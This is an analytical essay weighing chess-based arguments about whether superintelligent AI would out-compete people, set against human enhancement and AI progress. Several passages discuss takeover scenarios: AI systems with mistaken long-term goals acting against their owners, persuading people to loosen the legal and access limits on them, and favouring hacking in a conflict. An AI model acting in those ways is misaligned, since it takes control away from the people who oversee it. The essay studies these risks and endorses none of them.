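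In a 2017 study, Franke and colleagues tested modafinil, methylphenidate and caffeine on 39 chess players. The players played more than 3,000 fifteen-minute games against the engine Fritz, which the researchers had weakened to suit each player. None of the drugs improved results across all the games, and players who took them thought for longer and lost more games on time. When the researchers excluded the games lost on time, modafinil and methylphenidate did improve results. The drugs may therefore make people slightly better at a task but slower, which is a poor trade-off when competing with a machine.

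Training can greatly improve one skill without improving others. Around 1980 a student known as S.F. practised remembering digits for about 230 hours and went from seven digits to 79, but he could still remember only about six letters. Ordinary schooling has broader effects. In 2018 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education adds 1 to 5 IQ points. This compares well with the gain from embryo selection, and most countries already provide schooling.

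### Copying a brain into a computer

Whole-brain emulation would mean scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. The copy could think as fast as the hardware allowed, and people could make more copies. This is the only proposal here that could remove the biological limits altogether.

Whole brain emulation is the furthest of these proposals from working. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has almost 140,000 neurons. A simple simulation based on the map correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's. In 2025 another project mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse brain and found over 500 million connections. A human brain fills more than a million cubic millimetres.

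Larger maps would not be enough, because wiring alone doesn't show how strong each connection is or how it changes with experience. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, and they still can't simulate everything the worm does. Nobody can give a reliable date for a human emulation. If one did work, the copy might keep pace with other software, but the person scanned would be no faster than before.

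### Two decades against ten months

Between April 2025 and February 2026, METR's 50% time horizon for leading AI systems rose from about 110 minutes to about 12 hours. Hours of work and IQ points have no common scale, so this rise can't be converted into IQ points. But timing alone is a serious problem for genetic selection, because a child takes two decades to grow up. Even if AI progress slowed so much that the horizon doubled only every two years, it would double ten times in that period, from 12 hours to about 12,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. Such a long extrapolation may well be wrong, but it would have to be very wrong for a gain of 2.5 or even 11.5 IQ points to make up the difference.

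Drugs and education take effect much sooner, but their gains soon run out. A second dose of modafinil adds little except wakefulness, whereas each year's progress in AI builds on the last. Implants are improving and may reach the speed of normal speech within a few years, but a model writing 50 tokens a second is already 14 times as fast as normal speech.

Supporters can reply that the comparison assumes rapid AI progress. Progress might level off, or governments might stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI and for using the time to make people more intelligent. Given several decades, parents could use much better predictors to choose among embryos, and breeding in the laboratory might become possible.

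Small average gains would also have a proportionally larger effect at the top of the range. About 0.135% of people have an IQ above 145. If everyone gained 2.5 points, that share would rise to 0.23%, so there would be 1.7 times as many of them to do research and supervise machines. However, this would require nearly all parents to use embryo selection. Fewer than 3% of American babies are born through IVF, and if only their parents selected embryos, the number of people above 145 would rise by about 2%.

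The reply is sound but limited, and it makes enhancement depend on the slowdown. The halt would have to last at least twenty-five years, until the first selected children had grown up and trained, and people of today's ability would have to maintain it.

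## Arguing from these cases to superintelligence

Halting AI for a generation while people become more intelligent makes sense only if they would otherwise lose to superintelligence. Many who expect people to lose argue from chess. Their argument needs three premises:

1. Skill at chess passed the human range and kept rising.
2. The abilities that win conflicts and run economies will do the same.
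3. In conflicts and economies, as in chess, the side with more of these abilities wins.

If all three are true, people will lose to superintelligent machines as surely as grandmasters now lose to engines. Hardly anyone disputes what happened in chess, but people disagree about whether machines will also surpass humans in other abilities, and whether greater ability is enough to win.

### Yudkowsky's parable

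Yudkowsky (2025), in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, defends the argument with a story. Mr Humman, a club player in a small American town, believes that he is in the "top tier" of chess. In his view, everyone in that tier has learned all the important ideas, so they differ in style but none is really better than another. When an International Master called Mr Assi visits, Humman gives himself a 40% chance of winning. A young woman called Tessa looks up the rating he would need for that against a player rated 2400:

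2400 + 400 × log10(0.4/0.6) ≈ 2330

Humman is much weaker than a 2330-rated player, and he loses to Assi. He sees no danger until Assi takes his last rook, so he blames luck. He then offers to become Assi's partner, reasoning that two players with different strengths must be better than one.

Yudkowsky is arguing against the belief that the best humans are near the top of what is possible. Humman can't think of anything about chess that Assi knows and he doesn't, so he concludes that there is nothing. He admits that Assi plays faster, because anyone can see that, but not that Assi's moves are better. When he later objects that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, Tessa replies that such arguments would also show that a person is no more intelligent than a squirrel. Humman answers that any species with language and abstract thought is in the top tier of intelligence, and that squirrels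 are not.

Tessa would bet on Assi without knowing how he will win. Anyone who could predict all his moves could play as well as he does, but the two players' ratings are enough to predict the result. So being unable to think of a way for a superintelligence to defeat people is poor evidence that it couldn't. Yudkowsky ends the story with an example. While Humman is explaining that machines will always want his help, two mosquito-sized flying robots land on his neck and Tessa's, and both people die.

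But Assi earned his rating in games against other people. No superintelligence has a record of wars or business deals, so nobody can forecast a conflict with one in the same way. The story is a good answer to someone who feels safe because they can't imagine losing, but it gives much less reason to believe that machines will acquire the abilities to beat people.

### How much room is left above people

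Even if machines can surpass the best people, they might not surpass them by much. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Vinding uses chess to argue that the range of human ability is wide. He cites estimates that the best possible chess machine would be rated about 3600, roughly 700 points above Carlsen's highest rating. A beginner is about 2,500 points below Carlsen. On these figures, most of the distance from beginner to perfect play lies within the human range.

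The estimate of 3600 may be too low, since CCRL already rates Stockfish higher, though in a separate pool. Ratings are also a poor measure of how close a player is to perfection, because two nearly perfect players would draw almost every game and so have almost the same rating. With a gap of 700 points, the weaker player should expect to score fewer than 2 points in 100 games, so people could be close to the limit of an ability and still lose nearly every time.

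*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that AlphaZero's play is reassuringly familiar. AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries, and researchers found that its network calculated many of the things human players consider, such as which side has more material. It discovered no secret way to win quickly, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. The post predicts that a superintelligence asked to improve paperclip production would also give familiar advice, such as buying good equipment and building factories near raw materials, but would work out the details better.

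A player whose moves look familiar can still be unbeatable. The post predicts that AlphaZero would win 100 games before losing one to all the world's grandmasters working together and making one move a day. A commenter adds that chess may be too simple a guide. At noughts and crosses, a child can learn to draw with a perfect player. Chess gives a stronger player more room to outplay the child, and Go probably gives more still. War and business offer far more possible actions than Go, though luck plays a larger part in them.

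### One scale or many

The premise that machines will surpass people at other abilities as they did at chess depends on intelligence having a single scale, like a chess rating. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that it has no such scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Kelly therefore thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also expects trade-offs to prevent any one mind from being best at everything. He points out that after 200 years of industrial machinery, machines as a group exceed people at every physical feat, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

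In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander replies to a similar argument by Narayanan and Kapoor. He cites a 2017 spoof paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. Like intelligence, size has many dimensions, so it is hard to say whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but both were more intelligent than a tree shrew.

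A machine can exceed people on many dimensions at once, and Elo ratings work because something like this happens in chess. Tessa asks Humman to imagine every position that might arise in his games against a stronger player at his club. The stronger player would choose the better move in perhaps 90% of them. Humman may choose better in the rest, but he still loses most games. But KataGo's trouble with surrounded rings shows that a rating can fail badly as a summary of skill. Kelly's view gives some reason to hope that a superintelligence would have weaknesses too, though people would have to find them in time.

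The trade-offs are less reassuring. Tractors replaced farm horses even though they cannot jump fences. If separate machines were better than people at planning, engineering, persuasion and driving, the lack of a single machine that did all four would help people little.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further than Kelly, arguing that even human intelligence isn't general, because evolution shaped it for the tasks that helped people survive. In their view, Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, since ordinary computers play far better, and people admire him only because humans in general play badly. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have objected that a brain can learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real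 brains have little time, memory or data.

They also argue that specialised systems will do better than general ones, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. Humman uses the same theorem to deny that anyone can be better than him at chess. As Tessa points out, if the theorem worked that way, a five-year-old would play as well as he does. The theorem averages over every logically possible problem, including worlds where past experience is useless, but real problems have patterns that a good learner can use.

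Goldfeder and colleagues give little reason to hope that people will keep up. They want AI that can learn to outperform people at anything important that people do, and to do useful things that people can't. Although they reject the word "general", the machine they propose would satisfy the premise about other abilities.

### The step from chimpanzee to human

Yudkowsky and others often compare the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between chimpanzees and people. Vinding considers this misleading because people gained two things that chimpanzees lack altogether: technology that each generation improves, and a symbolic language for recording and developing ideas. A species can go from having no physics to having some only once. After that, even a much better physicist can only extend or correct what people already know.

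Vinding concludes that people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. People can, and they already have general theories of computing, economics and evolution. Vinding also quotes Ramez Naam, who applies such theories to a computer built around a star. Physics would limit how much it could compute, and the speed of light would limit how quickly it could exchange messages with another such computer.

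This is a good argument against treating superintelligence as magic, but general understanding helps only so much in a contest. A human chess player knows the rules and understands what a fork is, and still loses to a strong engine. A company can understand the economics of its industry and still go bankrupt because a rival makes better decisions.

Vinding also argues that human abilities grew mostly through culture, over thousands of years, as many brains exchanged and stored knowledge. He therefore doubts that one improved machine could suddenly leave everyone behind. He may be right about a single machine working alone, but machines can copy what they have learned directly to one another, which people cannot do. If exchanging knowledge was the main source of human power, a large group of machines might do it better. Tessa imagines a thousand copies of a mind that share every memory and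 skill. Since people already share knowledge, this would be only a difference of degree by Vinding's standard, but chess matches are also decided by differences of degree.

### Chaos and physical limits

Barak and Edelman wrote *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* when GPT-3 was still a leading example of what AI could do. They accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, including hacking and software engineering, but doubt that greater intelligence would help as much with long-term strategy, because events are harder to predict the further off they are. Beyond some point, they argue, the most sophisticated forecast is no better than a rule of thumb.

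The weather shows why. Suppose that any error in a forecast doubles every two days. Someone who measures today's weather ten times as accurately as before can then look ahead

2 × log2(10) ≈ 6.6 days

further with the same final error. Measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20 days. A superintelligence that predicted wars or elections would have similar trouble if small events could grow into large ones as quickly.

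Barak and Edelman also cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. But companies also want experience and social skill, and few candidates combine those with such a rare score. Scores also rose with company size, averaging 0.4 standard deviations above the mean for heads of the smallest group of companies and 0.6 for the middle group. Intelligence seems to help leaders somewhat, but we can't tell from these scores how much an ability far above the human range would help.

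Chaos also limits a planner less than it limits a forecaster. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather, because it responds when the temperature changes. A strategist can also respond to events as they happen, by keeping reserves and changing plans. Small advantages add up over many decisions. A gambler with a 52% chance of winning each even-money bet can't predict any one of them well, but has about an 89% chance of being ahead after 1,000 bets and is almost certain to be ahead after 10,000.

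A commenter on the essay objects that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works, but the AI would also have to recognise that plan among many that fail. Even so, the essay would need to rule out any large advantage in strategy, and the evidence from weather and army tests is far too weak for that.

Physical limits are firmer. The EA Forum post points out that a superintelligence would still have to obey the conservation of energy and would need a source of power. An engine that takes in heat at 600°C and releases it at 20°C can turn at most 66% of the heat into work, however intelligent its designer. Good steam power stations already convert about 45% at that temperature, so even a perfect engineer could get only about 50% more work from the same fuel.

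Such limits leave little room for some abilities to grow, but a great deal for others. They also apply equally to both sides in a conflict, just as armies with rifles and armies with spears both obeyed the conservation of energy. Kelly suggests that the limit of intelligence might be at or slightly above the human level, but gives no reason for this. Alexander compares this to measuring the fastest human runner at about 25 miles an hour and concluding that nothing in the universe can go faster.

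### People with tools

Chess players normally can't use outside help during a match, but people in a real conflict will use every tool they have, including other AI systems. Barak and Edelman therefore think the question is whether an AI with long-term goals could defeat people helped by AI without such goals, rather than people on their own.

Barak and Edelman call a task short-term if someone can judge the result when it is finished, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. Running a company for ten years is a long-term task. They imagine one company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and another run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive could understand the reason and check whether the share rose. In the second, the AI chief executive might have a plan that made sense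 only as a whole, like a queen sacrifice that pays off in every one of thousands of continuations. The board would have to trust it for years before seeing whether the plan worked. Barak and Edelman doubt that sensible boards would agree to this, or that such plans would work much better than ones people can follow in an unpredictable world.

They also expect long-term strategy to be hard to learn. If each step of a plan carries a 1% risk of a dead end, 37% of attempts get through 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. An AI that learned only from complete successes would have almost nothing to learn from on the longer plans. METR's time horizons show rapid progress on tasks of several hours despite this difficulty, but plans that last for years are still a very different problem.

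Narayanan and Kapoor make the more sweeping claim, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that people who use AI are at least as intelligent as the AI itself, in any sense of the word that is useful. They count people's tools as part of human ability. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that better AI can therefore improve both sides of a comparison between people and machines.

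As *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies, this makes the claim true by definition, because it counts every gain in AI as a gain for people. By the same definition, Carlsen with Stockfish on his phone is one of the best chess players in the world. Stockfish would play about as well without him, since people now add little or nothing to an engine's play.

The definition also assumes that the tools keep serving the people who use them. A chess engine does, because it can only suggest moves. A system that can spend money, write software and give orders to other systems might act against its owner's interests, by mistake or because its training gave it the wrong goal. Even a simple program can serve its owner badly by following its instructions exactly, as the one that sold E-minis did in 2010. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that training on short tasks might accidentally produce an AI with long-term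 goals, but they think preventing this would be easier than giving an AI the right long-term goals.

People would also need to know which of their AI advisers to trust. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so a clever system could explain its reasoning to a simpler one. This works well for a proof but badly for a ten-year plan, the kind of decision they want to leave to people.

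### Power and intelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that power matters more than intelligence, and they define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". This challenges the premise that the more able side wins. Prime ministers are seldom the most intelligent people in their countries, and a brilliant prisoner still can't open the cell door. Against a superintelligence, people would start with more power, like a chess player who begins with extra pieces.

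*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people used their intelligence to develop technology, which gave them most of their power. It accepts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's point that the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, but says they make up for this by hiring people who are. An AI with money could also hire people, or run more copies of itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide contains a better argument that doesn't depend on definitions. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it, in laws, access to money and machinery, and organisations' willingness to use it. The system can't remove these limits by improving its own design, just as a chess engine that starts a game without its queen can't restore the missing piece by calculating better.

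But people enforce most of these limits and can change their minds. A superintelligence would by definition have better social skills than humans, so it might persuade them to give it more access. They might also do so because their competitors already had. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as partly a recommendation, so they don't assume that the limits will survive automatically. They show that a more intelligent machine won't necessarily win if people keep the limits in place.

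### Trading with a stronger party

People might also survive by being useful. Humman appeals to the economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which explains how a country can gain from trade with another that is worse at producing everything. Tessa gives an example:

| | Time to make a sausage | Time to make a bun |
|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Rich country | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

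If they exchange one sausage for one bun, the poor country spends an hour making a sausage and gets a bun that would have taken it two hours. The rich country spends a minute making a bun and gets a sausage that would have taken it two minutes. Both gain, but the rich country saves only one minute. If it has to spend more than a minute checking that each sausage is safe to eat, it is better off making its own.

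Assi has the same problem with Humman's offer, because explaining a question and checking the answer would take him longer than working it out himself. The law also doesn't guarantee that the weaker side can live on what it earns. In the example, an hour's work in the poor country buys what the rich country makes in a minute. The law doesn't rule out theft either, and Tessa points out that settlers in America often found it more profitable to take land than to trade with the people living there.

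Some readers of the story called Humman a caricature. Another replied that people at Google DeepMind were seriously using comparative advantage to argue that AI would turn out well. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people could find some work alongside machines that are better at everything, as long as checking that work takes few resources and the machines, or their owners, respect people's property.

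### The features that favoured machines in chess

Even if conflicts and economies reward intelligence, machines may not master them as they mastered chess. Chess has four features that made this easier, and most real problems share them only in part:

| Feature of chess | Conflicts | Markets | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Few that both sides must obey | Some, but laws and products change | Nature's laws are fixed but partly unknown |
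| Full information | No, since each side hides its plans | No, though many prices are public | No, since experiments must supply the facts |
| Cheap practice | Only in simulation | Much past data, but no replays | In mathematics and programming, rarely in medicine |
| Quick results | In cyberattacks, rarely in wars | In trading, not in long investments | In mathematics, rarely in medicine |

**Fixed rules** let AlphaZero play against itself without anyone telling it what would happen after each move. They also protect the weaker player, since the engine can't invent a new piece. It would be harder for a machine to learn what works in a war, but both sides could invent weapons their opponents had never seen. People would have the advantage as long as they controlled the laboratories and factories.

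**Full information** is less important than it seems. In 2017 the program Libratus beat four leading professionals at a two-player form of poker, in which each player's cards are hidden. But poker players know which cards exist and how the game can end. A general may not know how many enemies there are or what they want, and calculation cannot replace a spy's report on either.

The lack of **fast, safe practice** is a bigger obstacle. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Developers couldn't let a car crash millions of times to see what went wrong. Nor can a government replay a war to try another strategy, whereas a chess program, as Barak and Edelman point out, can return to an earlier position and try a different move.

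Alexander answers in the AI Futures Project's essay that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so self-driving cars have progressed slowly more because machines learned inefficiently than because driving requires a lot of practice. This is mostly right, though the teenagers had already spent years learning how people and objects move. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would need much less practice than current systems, and might use what it had learned from other tasks. In war it would still have to rely heavily on simulations, and an enemy would look for faults in them, much as the attacker did with KataGo.

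**Quick results** matter most in science. Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems such as ageing. Cells take time to grow, and physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Suppose a two-year project consists of six months of thinking and 18 months of experiments. Thinking a thousand times faster would shorten it to about 18 months, making the project only a third faster.

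Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. If the machine chose them well enough to need only a third as many, the project would take six months. AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape without a new experiment, although it was trained on shapes that scientists had measured over decades. Tessa mentions another AI model that designed new bacteria-infecting viruses, some of which worked at the first attempt. How much machines could speed up science therefore depends on how many of today's experiments are necessary, which nobody knows for most fields.

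People also learn badly when practice is hard to get and results are slow, so the missing features would probably shrink a machine's lead in war or politics without giving people the lead. Some parts of a conflict still have these features. Breaking into a computer network allows easy practice and gives quick results, while winning over a hostile population does neither. Chess players have to use the same board, but in a conflict a machine could avoid the tasks it found hard to learn and concentrate on hacking. People could disconnect important equipment from the network, but they would probably have to do it before the attack began.
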